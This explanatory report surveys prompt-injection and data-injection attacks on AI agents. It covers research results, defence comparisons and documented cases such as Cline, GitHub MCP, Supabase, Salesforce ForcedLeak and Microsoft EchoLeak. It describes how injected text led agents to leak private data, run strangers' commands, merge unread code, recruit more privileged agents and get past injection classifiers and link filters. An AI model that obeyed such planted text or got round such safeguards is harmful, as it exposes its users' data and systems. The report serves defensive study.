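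An agent started from an administrator's account then processed the ticket. Its job was to read and categorise tickets, but it recruited a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied information from a restricted ticket into the original ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it. In other tests, agents gave a user an administrator's role and emailed data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on in all of these tests.

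The agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Three default settings also made the recruitment possible: the available language models supported it, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the others. According to AppOmni, administrators often did not realise that their agents were on a team. Anyone who reviewed the ticket-reading agent alone would have found that it could not edit a record.

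ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works only if the powerful agent can act without a person's approval, so a company's exposure depends on how it has set up its agents. AppOmni did not estimate how many companies were exposed. It also had a commercial interest, since it announced a product for blocking these attacks on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025).

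Costello recommends requiring approval for any tool that can change records or send email, and separating agents into teams by task. An attacker could still mislead the ticket-reading agent, but that agent couldn't call on a record-editing agent.

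## Can false data misdirect an agent without any hidden instruction?

Yes, and the agent can still be doing the task its user set. Suppose the office manager has told the lunch agent to accept order changes only from the finance director. If the caterer emails the agent asking it to double the order, that is instruction injection, and an agent that follows the manager's rule will refuse. But if the caterer can make the agent misread who sent a message, so that a request for sixty lunches seems to come from the finance director, the agent will double the order *because* it follows the rule. This is data injection, in which the model treats hostile content as a trusted fact.

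A false headcount is a weaker form of the same attack. The agent can see that the number came from the caterer and give it little weight, whereas an agent that misidentifies the sender can't use the source to decide how much weight to give the information.

### Trusted and untrusted data

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the data an agent works with into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data comes from the tool or the agent itself, such as the sender's address on an email, the web address of a page or the name of the tool the agent has just called. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can control, directly or indirectly, such as an email's subject and body or a comment on a web page. A single tool response usually contains both. For example, an email tool returns the sender's address, which the mail service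 supplied, together with the body, where the sender could write anything.

Their paper defines each attack with an equation. In both, the model receives instructions, trusted data and untrusted data, and the attacker has added text to the untrusted data. Instruction injection succeeds if the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions, and data injection succeeds if the output is almost the same as if that text had been part of the trusted data.

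False data can misdirect an agent without any other failure. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, its tools and the websites it visits are benign and work correctly, and that the attacker can only post or send content like any other member of the public. They also assume that the attacker knows how the agent's data is laid out, which the researchers found out for every product they attacked.

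### Demonstrations on live products

On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review from an ordinary account and asked a web agent to summarise the reviews. When the agent tried to open more reviews, it clicked a one-click purchase button instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser, all of which people already use.

Three programming agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) failed in two other ways. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion where anyone could comment. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command on the user's computer. In the other, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The agent mistook text in the proposal's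 description for the record of a check it had already done, and merged harmful code it had never read.

Assistants connected to email and chat similarly misidentified who sent a message. ChatGPT and Claude each named the wrong sender of an email, and Claude Code attributed an ordinary Slack member's message to the channel's administrator. These errors can matter even when no money or code moves, because many office rules depend on who said something.

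Most of these agents asked for approval before they acted, but this gave users limited protection. Claude in Chrome's dialog showed the website but not the button it would click. Claude Code asked to install a package "as suggested by maintainer", repeating the attacker's false claim to the one person who might have caught it. A user who opened the discussion page separately would have seen the real author.

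Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all four vendors before submitting the paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi writes in *Agent Data Injection*, a post from the research group, that the shopping attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. One product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the attack because it gives each item on a page a random code that an attacker can't easily predict.

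### How often does it succeed?

To measure the weakness apart from any particular product, the researchers gave six models 157 test cases. Each case paired a tool response with a simple question about it, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack counted as successful if the model answered with the attacker's data. Of the cases, 112 used JSON, a common format that stores data as named fields, and 45 used simplified web pages.

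| Model | Success on JSON data | Success on web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

These models all date from the second half of 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the newest ones. The tested models could generally read the data when there was no attack, answering 81 to 85 percent of the JSON questions and nearly all of the web questions correctly.

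In the next test, an agent running on GPT-5.2 did simulated work in an office, a bank, a chat system and a travel agency. The researchers ran 935 existing instruction-injection attacks and 108 new data-injection attacks, first with no defence beyond the model's own training and then with various defences added. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7 percent of cases, with or without the added defences, and data injection succeeded far more often.

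| Defence | How it works | Data injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for hostile instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has another model judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first, then has separate agents carry it out | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine field | 28.7% |
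| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Tracks the influence of outside data more thoroughly | 0.0% |

The contrast is real, but it probably overstates how well the defences work against instructions. The 935 attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for them. The researchers wrote the 108 data attacks themselves to exploit a weakness that few developers had been training against. An attacker who adapts instructions to a particular defence may well succeed more than 0.7 percent of the time.

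Still, the reasons for the failures are convincing. Prompt Guard 2 looks for text that reads like an order, and it flagged 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the data attacks, which contained no such text. AlignmentCheck checks whether an action serves the user's request. In a data-injection attack, the action usually does, or would if the data were true. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 attacks through and referred the other 14 to a person, but only one of those 14 warnings identified the false data as the problem. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, which could have led the person to investigate the wrong thing.

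Planning ahead has a similar gap. An agent may settle on "find the finance director's latest request and update the order" before it opens any emails, and no email can then change the plan. But the agent still has to get the number of lunches from the emails.

### What would fix it?

The proposed remedies all try to keep trusted and untrusted data apart, and they differ mostly in what they cost.

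Random codes add the least overhead of these defences. In the tests on single questions, they cut the attack success rate on JSON data to 3 percent or less. On web pages they cut it to zero, unless the attacker guessed the right code, in which case it rose to between 60 and 100 percent. The codes worked less well in the full agent test, where more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, because some tasks use a whole list at once. An agent adding up every transaction in an account, for example, may include a false one without checking its code. The codes still seem worth having, because the agent completed 83.3 percent of its ordinary tasks with them, against 86.5 percent with no added defence.

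Sanitising the untrusted text, which here means removing anything a model might mistake for part of the surrounding record, also blocked most attacks on single questions. But it damaged web addresses, file paths and other material the model needed. Correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent on JSON data, and by more on web pages.

The only defence that stopped every attack was CaMeL in strict mode, but the agent then completed just 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks. CaMeL labels data with its provenance and enforces rules about how the agent may use it. In normal mode, it missed some attacks it should have caught because a programming error made it lose some labels. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

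Progent's written rules interfere little with ordinary work (81.4 percent of tasks completed), but somebody has to write them, and they help only where they cover the detail that the attacker has falsified. For example, restricting the lunch agent to one caterer doesn't stop it from ordering too many lunches, so the rules would also need to cap orders at forty.

### When the tool returns false information

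Separating trusted from untrusted data would not help if the trusted data were false. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more drastic case in the laboratory in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. They placed a program between each agent and its tools to change what the tools returned. A real attacker might get a similar result by manipulating search rankings or by adding material to a database that accepts public contributions.

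The study covered more than 11,000 runs with five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2024, so the error rates are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

In the first part, agents searched for evidence and judged whether claims were true. The researchers replaced one, three or five of every ten search results with false passages and measured how often the agents reached the wrong verdict, excluding cases where they declined to give one. The agents were wrong 7.9 percent of the time without false passages, 40.2 percent with one in ten, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. So most of the damage came from the first few false passages, and an attacker would not need to control most of the search results. Error rates varied widely between models. With one false passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet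 was wrong 29.3 percent of the time and Qwen2.5 71.1 percent.

The models also treated tone as a sign of truth. When the researchers reworded true claims cautiously, writing "results suggest" instead of "results prove", the agents rejected them about twice as often (14.5 percent against 6.8 percent). Confident wording did not help them spot false claims. This is a problem for agents that read scientific papers, because careful authors hedge.

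The second part tested agents on a network of 9,878 real papers, to which the researchers had added invented ones whose citations led in circles or to dead ends. An agent could be caught just by following references, without accepting anything false about the subject. GPT-4o entered these traps in 94.6 percent of runs, Qwen2.5 in 96.1 percent, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3 percent. Trapped agents spent roughly half or more of their ten allowed tool calls on the invented papers. Llama 3 seems to have done best, at 5.6 percent, but it followed references in only eight runs and fell into the trap in seven of them.

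Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting false links are separate abilities, and that models resistant to one are often vulnerable to the other. Their results only partly support this. Features of the fake material that predicted success in one kind of attack were little better than chance at predicting it in the other. But among the models other than Llama 3, which was barely tested on links, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to both attacks and Qwen2.5 the least. Five models are too few to settle the question.

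Developers train agents to rely on tools because models otherwise make things up. An agent that more readily trusts a search result over its own memory invents fewer facts, but is also more easily misled when the result is false.

### Falsified records in IT repair

Some companies use agents to diagnose and repair their computer systems. The agents read telemetry, meaning the logs, performance figures and other records the systems produce as they run. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) notes that some agents only suggest repairs, while others make them.

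Outsiders can put false information into telemetry, which looks trustworthy because the company's own machines write it. Those machines record what outsiders do, and part of the record may be in the outsiders' own words. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) showed that someone with no special access could mislead a repair agent this way. In the experiments, which used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the false records suggested a plausible but wrong cause for a fault. The agent then chose a harmful repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that had a known security hole. Two commercial prompt-injection filters, from Microsoft and Meta, did not reliably stop the attack.

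This case is borderline between the two forms of injection because a record that points to a particular repair resembles an order to make it. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary instruction injection because the agent keeps its original goal and chooses the harmful repair as the best way to reach it.

Pasquini and colleagues sanitised the telemetry, which blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its job. Choi and colleagues got a much worse result from sanitising. The difference makes sense because a repair agent rarely needs the words that a visitor typed, whereas an office agent often needs the caterer's words to do anything useful. However, Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the modelled companies did not know about the attack, so their attack success rates may not carry over to a company that has prepared for it.

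### When does a second measurement help?

An agent can check data against a second source to see whether it is false. This works if whoever falsified the first source could not also falsify the second. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of falsifying each of two temperature readings. If the readings are independent, the chance that both are false is one in a hundred. If both pass through the same server, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of gaining control of it, the chance that both are false is still one in ten. The attacker can also make the two readings agree, which makes the false value more convincing.

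Many apparent second opinions fail this test. Calling the same tool again will probably return the same false answer. A second model that reads the same text can make the same mistake, which is part of why AlignmentCheck failed. Search results don't each count as an independent measurement either. In Zhan and colleagues' study, one false passage in ten was enough to mislead agents that had no separate source to consult. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models noticed contradictions between tool outputs when explicitly told to look for them, so a second source may not help an agent that hasn't been told to compare.

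Ordinary software can make the comparison more safely. In the code-review demonstration, the software running the agent had carried out every real tool call, so it could have compared its own list of calls with the steps required before a merge and found that the agent had never opened the code. The proposal's description could not have altered that list. Similarly, before running a maintainer's command, the software could ask the hosting site directly for the comment's author. Choi and colleagues remark that a developer who rechecks everything by hand defeats the purpose of using an agent, but these checks take none of the developer's time.

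*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on telemetry in which an attacker sends false failure reports about sound software packages so that a programming agent recommends a malicious one instead. The paper suggests comparing the events that users' programs sent with those that the analysis system received. This would reveal tampering in transit, but not false reports that an attacker submitted through the normal route. For those, the paper suggests checking whether a single source accounts for most of the bad results, such as 90 percent of a tool's failures. A company can also check a proposed repair against a source independent of its own logs. For example, a public list of known security holes would have shown that the older program in Pasquini and colleagues' example was unsafe.

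Physical measurements are in some ways the easiest to check. If a heater's controller reports 40 degrees, a separate probe with its own connection can confirm it, and the probe will catch a broken sensor as readily as a false reading. Two instruments never agree perfectly, so someone has to set a tolerance, and errors smaller than that will go undetected. A larger gap shows that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. The heater should then switch off, or at least wait for a person, because an agent asked to choose between the readings might pick the false one.

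Some facts cannot be checked with an instrument. If an email says that a supplier has changed its bank account, a clerk can still phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived. But if a customer writes that she now wants a product in blue, only she can confirm it. A second reading also offers no protection against instruction injection, because every number the agent has may be correct.

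## Which attacks on company systems have been documented?

Most documented cases are demonstrations in which security researchers plant text in a product that companies use, show that its agent acts on the text, tell the vendor and later publish their findings. Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, by June 2025, such data-stealing attacks had turned up in "a dozen different products". A demonstration proves that an attack can work against the real product, but the victim is usually the researchers' own test account.

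Researchers carried out five of the six attacks below. In the other, at the software company Cline, an unknown outsider put unwanted software on strangers' computers. The four cases in which the agent ran or wrote something come first, followed by the two in which it only leaked data.

### Cline's software-build queue (early 2026)

Cline makes a programming agent and develops it publicly on GitHub, a website where people store and discuss code. GitHub can automatically run a project's routine jobs, such as testing changes and publishing new versions. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job in which an agent running on Claude read and answered every new issue (a bug report or request).

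Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands on the machine that handled its job, though its official permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). But its job shared a store of temporary files with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. Anyone who took control of the agent could tamper with those files to get the nightly job's publishing credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases.

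In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw, testing it on a copy of the project and reporting it to Cline on 1 January. After three more attempts to reach someone, Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Somebody else had apparently used it by then. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from late January whose title contained instructions copied from Khan's test project, which was public at the time (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). On 17 February, an unknown party used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (grith.ai,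 2026). Fewer people may have been affected than that title suggests, because automated systems also download packages.

The unauthorised February release was possible only because Cline had made a mistake in its repair. The company had removed the issue-reading agent, stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared files and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public library that distributes the program, and the stolen one kept working. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that the stolen credentials were still valid. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. It revoked the right one a week later, after the release.

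Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed users' data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline's own program was unchanged. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter, partly because the same account had just probed a test project that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters. That is plausible, although bug hunters don't normally install software on strangers' computers. The harm seems to have been minor, though people had to find and remove an agent they had never asked for.

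The agent's role in the credential theft is still an inference. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February but could not tell whether the intruder had come in through the agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also cautions that nobody had publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential. The issue that Bargury recovered makes the agent the most likely route.

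### GitHub's connector (May 2025)

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated using GitHub's official MCP server. Many programmers have both public and private projects. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project, so a stranger could write text that an agent using the server would read.

The agent was Claude Desktop, running on Claude Opus 4 and connected to a GitHub account that the researchers had set up. It could read that account's private projects and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can see and discuss. When the user asked it to look at the open issues on a public project, it read the hostile issue, collected information from the private projects and put it in a public pull request. The information included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to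 move to South America.

GitHub could not fix this by patching its server, because the server had correctly carried out every request it received. Invariant Labs instead advised users to limit what the agent can access, for example to one project per session, and offered its own product for enforcing such rules. The company says the agent remains fully functional "within authorized boundaries". That slightly overstates the case, because a programmer whose task involves two projects would have to split the work or relax the rule.

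Nobody outside the demonstration lost anything. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure for how many.

### Supabase's connector (mid-2025)

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. The security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack in which the hostile text arrived in a support ticket, which any customer of the business using the database could have written. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the agent, Cursor, used an account with access to the whole database. Supabase lets developers set rules for which rows of a table each user may see, but this account was exempt from them.

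A developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets. The agent read the hostile ticket, looked up private data and leaked it by writing it into a company record, in a text field that the attacker could see.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that the connector does not "bypass" the database's rules, but concedes that the agent in this case had higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database enforced its rules correctly but those rules did not apply to the agent. As with Hardy's compiler, the attacker benefited from an action that passed the permission check.

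Supabase had tried adding an instruction to each query result that told the model not to follow commands inside it. It had also tested this wording on weaker models and experimented with classifiers, models that here label text as dangerous or safe. The company says these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now tells developers never to connect an agent to production data, the live data a business runs on. It also lets them restrict the agent to one project or a few groups of tools, and its current documentation recommends a read-only mode by default.

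Read-only mode would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, since the agent can read private data and may have another way to pass it on.

In September 2025, Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. However, a business might not notice a leak, because the agent's queries come from an account that is allowed to make them.

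### Azure DevOps (July 2026)

Companies use Microsoft's Azure DevOps to store code, build software and keep internal documents. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), researchers at Manifold Security found and demonstrated an attack through the service's official MCP server. The attacker needed access to one project, which a contractor might have, so fewer people could have tried this attack than could have opened an issue at Cline.

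An attacker could write a pull request description containing text that the website did not display but the agent still received. When a colleague of the attacker asked the agent to review the change, the agent had that colleague's permissions across all their projects.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent reviewing the attacker's pull request accessed an automated build process in a project the attacker could not access, retrieved a confidential page from that project's wiki, and posted the contents on the pull request. The human reviewer could not have seen the hostile text by reading the description on the website. Underhill notes that some companies start such reviews automatically, without anyone having to ask the agent.

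Microsoft had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help a model tell it apart from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build results but not to pull request descriptions. Extending the marking to descriptions would close that gap, although the researchers say spotlighting only makes attacks harder. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report. The attack was a proof of concept, and Underhill describes no theft from a real company.

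### Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025)

Businesses use Salesforce to keep records of customers and sales prospects. Its Web-to-Lead feature turns enquiries from a form on a company's public website into sales records. Agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform could later read these records, so anyone who could fill in the form could write text for an agent to read. The agents also had access to the company's customer records.

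Researchers at Noma Security showed that text submitted this way could make an agent send customer data out of the company. They called the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), which gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. The research was a demonstration, and the score reflects what an attacker could have done.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* (2025) reports that by 8 September, Salesforce had stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside an approved list and had regained control of an expired address involved in the attack. These fixes don't prevent attackers from submitting hostile text, because the public must still be able to fill in the form. Customers were therefore also advised to search their existing sales records for unusual submissions, which could include hostile text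 from before the fixes.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025)

Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In the EchoLeak case (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws), the hostile text came in an ordinary email, so anyone who knew an employee's address could have sent it.

Researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Copilot send out whatever was in its context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The employee did not have to click anything, and Copilot did not need write access. Read access to internal material was enough once the attacker had a way to extract Copilot's answer.

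Microsoft had already installed defences against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email got past a classifier designed to detect prompt injection, and that the attack bypassed a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. Each defence may have stopped simpler attacks, but the researchers found a way around each one and combined these methods.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published in June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not obtained sensitive user data. The flaw was serious and existed in a widely used product for at least four months, but no victims are publicly known.

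### What have real attackers done?

Demonstrations show which attacks are possible, but not which ones criminals are trying. Two reports from April 2026 describe searches for hostile text that people had already put on the web.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for known prompt-injection patterns. The archive gains 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. According to SecurityWeek, many matches were false alarms from research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove them.

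The number of pages that Google classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the visitor's computer, but Google thought the simple example it published was unlikely to work. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods described in recent research.

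This scan counts pages with hostile text, so it measures attempts. Google left out social media, and a web archive does not contain private emails, support tickets or sales records. The scan could therefore have entirely missed a wave of attacks like the Microsoft, Salesforce or Supabase cases. Searching for known patterns also favours crude and familiar attacks over new ones, which may be part of why Google found so few sophisticated examples.

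Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten hostile texts that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Their aims included committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint collected these texts as examples and did not estimate how common such pages are.

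Forcepoint's report is compatible with Google's. It sounds more alarming because Forcepoint picked out the dangerous pages, while Google describes the typical page. Sewani also says the impact depends on the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

The phrase "in the wild", which also appears in the titles of Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* and Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues' *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), can be misleading here. It means that somebody has placed hostile text outside a test. A scan of web pages cannot show whether any agent read the text, obeyed it and had the access to do damage. Investigators need records of the agent's activity to establish that, and those records can look normal because the agent acts with legitimate permissions.

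Of the six cases above, only Cline's involves a probable success by someone other than the researchers who reported the flaw. In its 2026 warning about poisoned tools, Microsoft said there had been other successful attacks but named no victim. There may well be more successful attacks than have been made public, since companies have little reason to announce them and may not recognise them.

### Misuse without prompt injection

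Criminals can also misuse a company's AI tool without any prompt injection. For example, thieves who take over an employee's computer could tell the company's payment agent to send them money. The agent would be following instructions that appear to come from its authorized user.

That is an ordinary intrusion, because the thieves had to break in first and nobody planted text for the agent to find. If they had used the stolen access to hide instructions in an invoice that the agent later read on someone else's behalf, the second step would be prompt injection.

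The distinction affects which defence would help. Screening documents for hostile instructions does not stop an intruder who instructs the tool directly. Limiting what the tool may do, or requiring a second person to approve large transfers, could help in both cases.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make an agent easy to steal from. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists them as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. All six cases fit this pattern if the second column of the table below covers any valuable access and the last column covers any consequential action.

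| Case | Untrusted text | Valuable access | Way to act or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Titles of public issues | A build machine that shared files with the publishing job | Running commands |
| GitHub | Public issues | The user's private projects | Opening a public pull request |
| Supabase | Customers' support tickets | The whole database | Writing to a ticket |
| Azure DevOps | Pull request descriptions | Every project open to the reviewer | Posting on the pull request |
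| Salesforce | Enquiries from a public web form | Customer records | Sending output to an outside address |
| Microsoft | Incoming email | Internal emails and documents | Sending data to an outside address |

Each ability is useful on its own, and an agent often needs all three. Handling support tickets, for example, requires reading what customers write, looking up their accounts and replying. The ServiceNow demonstration followed the same pattern, except that the agent that read the ticket had to get another agent to edit the records.

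The theft requires untrusted text, valuable access and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them stops it. Salesforce restricted the way out, and Supabase's read-only mode does something similar. Supabase's advice to use test data removes the valuable access. Removing the untrusted text is usually the hardest option because the agent has to read it to do its work, and Cline did so only by giving up the agent.

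Loose versions of the rule are less useful. Supabase restates it "in technical terms" as a model that interprets language, can call tools on its own and has access to private data. That describes almost any company agent, including one that reads only text written by its own user, so it does little to help developers tell a risky design from a safer one.

The rule also depends on an accurate list of what the agent can reach. At Cline, the agent could reach another job's publishing credentials only because the two jobs shared a store of temporary files. Somebody checking the agent's permissions on the project would have missed this and seen only that it could read public code and write to issues.

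## What has been shown for laboratory instruments and scientific job queues?

There is much less evidence about laboratory instruments and scientific job queues than about company software. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of prompt injection against a working laboratory or research computing centre.

Laboratories have suffered ordinary cyberattacks, in which no one planted text for an AI agent to read. In 2024, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) hit Synnovis, a British network of pathology laboratories. The attack cost about $41.5 million and disrupted more than 10,000 health appointments, according to Lab Manager.

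The nearest case for computing centres is a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, which showed that hidden text in a code repository could make Claude Code run commands that gave an outsider access to a developer's machine, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* explains that researchers can run agents like Claude Code on Triton, a cluster at Aalto University in Finland. The weakness probably exists on clusters too, but the demonstration did not involve one. Some centres already warn their users. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, lists hidden instructions in documentation, code and web pages among the risks.

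The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that these systems are safe, because few laboratories let agents run their instruments yet and a computing centre might not notice an attack. The available evidence is threat analyses, simulations and a few experiments on real machines. The experiments on laboratory instruments seem to have had no attacker, and those with an attacker took place outside laboratories.

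### The hijacked authorized agent

The most detailed threat analysis for computing centres is *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (July 2026), by Jie Li of Texas Tech University. Li describes a "hijacked authorized agent", which acts outside its assigned task because of something it read during ordinary work. The user's account permits every step the agent takes. The attacker has not stolen a password, gained administrator rights or changed the model, and the scheduler works properly. The attacker can only influence something the agent will read, run or receive, and Li lists five ways to do this.

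| What the attacker can influence | Examples on a cluster |
|---|---|
| A scientific file | A simulation log, a result file or the notes that describe a dataset |
| Text produced around a job | Printed output, error messages or accounting notes |
| A tool's description or output | A program that converts files, or an MCP server |
| Shared storage | Temporary "scratch" space, or a folder that collaborators use |
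| Another agent | A message or a half-finished file that it passes on |

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The researcher also belongs to project B and is allowed to submit jobs to several parts of the cluster. Somebody has added hostile text to the failed job's log, which the agent has to read for the error messages. The text leads the agent to open project B's files or start an unrelated job.

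Shared storage makes this easier for an attacker because text in a shared folder can stay there until an agent opens it, so the attacker and the victim don't need to use the cluster at the same time.

### Why the cluster's records look normal

After this attack, the cluster's own records would show only permitted actions by the researcher. The login system correctly identified the researcher. The file permissions let the researcher open project B's files, so the agent can too. The quota system records how much computing time the account used, but not whether the researcher wanted the job. Barriers between users don't help because everything happens in one user's session.

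Monitoring outgoing data may also miss a leak, because an agent routinely sends what it has read to the company that runs its language model, over an encrypted connection that the centre has approved. A record of the agent's actions would show that it opened project B, but not whether the researcher or the tampered log prompted it to.

Li accepts that these controls still reduce the risk. Permissions protect every project the researcher doesn't belong to, and a quota caps the loss. But the centre has no record of the agent's assigned task, so it can't check the agent's actions against it.

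Writing down the task would help, but this is hard because scientific work is exploratory. Somebody fixing a job in project A may have a good reason to look at a working script in project B. Li leaves open how precisely users can define a task in advance. Unusual behaviour is not a reliable sign of an attack either, since the Harvard agents described earlier cancelled a tenth of their jobs and loosened file permissions with no attacker involved.

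Li's reasoning is convincing, but Li tested no agents and reports no success rates. Li proposes a benchmark called TaskBound to measure them. Each test would pair a user's task with an explicit policy and an automatic check for violations. The planned tests cover scheduler commands, access to files from other projects, and silent changes to scientific settings or records. No TaskBound results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

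Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, also found a "near-total absence" of benchmarks for attacks that use up scientific computing resources. They warn that an attacker could jam laboratory robots by sending malformed commands through an agent. This scenario is also hypothetical, as they did not test it on a robot.

### Simulated laboratory tools

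Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, measured how an agent behaves when something tries to make it use scientific tools unsafely. They wrote 30 simulated tools, each a function with settings such as reactor temperature, and specified which settings or combinations of settings would be hazardous for each tool. They then used GPT-4o to generate 120 tasks, which human experts reviewed.

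The agent, which also ran on GPT-4o by default, did the tasks under normal instructions and with a "malicious experiment instructor", a second agent that tried to persuade it to use hazardous practices. The researchers repeated both tests with a monitor that was given the tools' operating rules and tracked the agent's tool use. An automatic check classified each tool call as safe or unsafe, and people judged a random sample of the tasks.

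| Instructor | Monitor | Tool calls that passed the automatic safety check | Sampled tasks that people judged safe and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Off | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Malicious | Off | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Benign | On | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Malicious | On | 47.5% | 60.0% |

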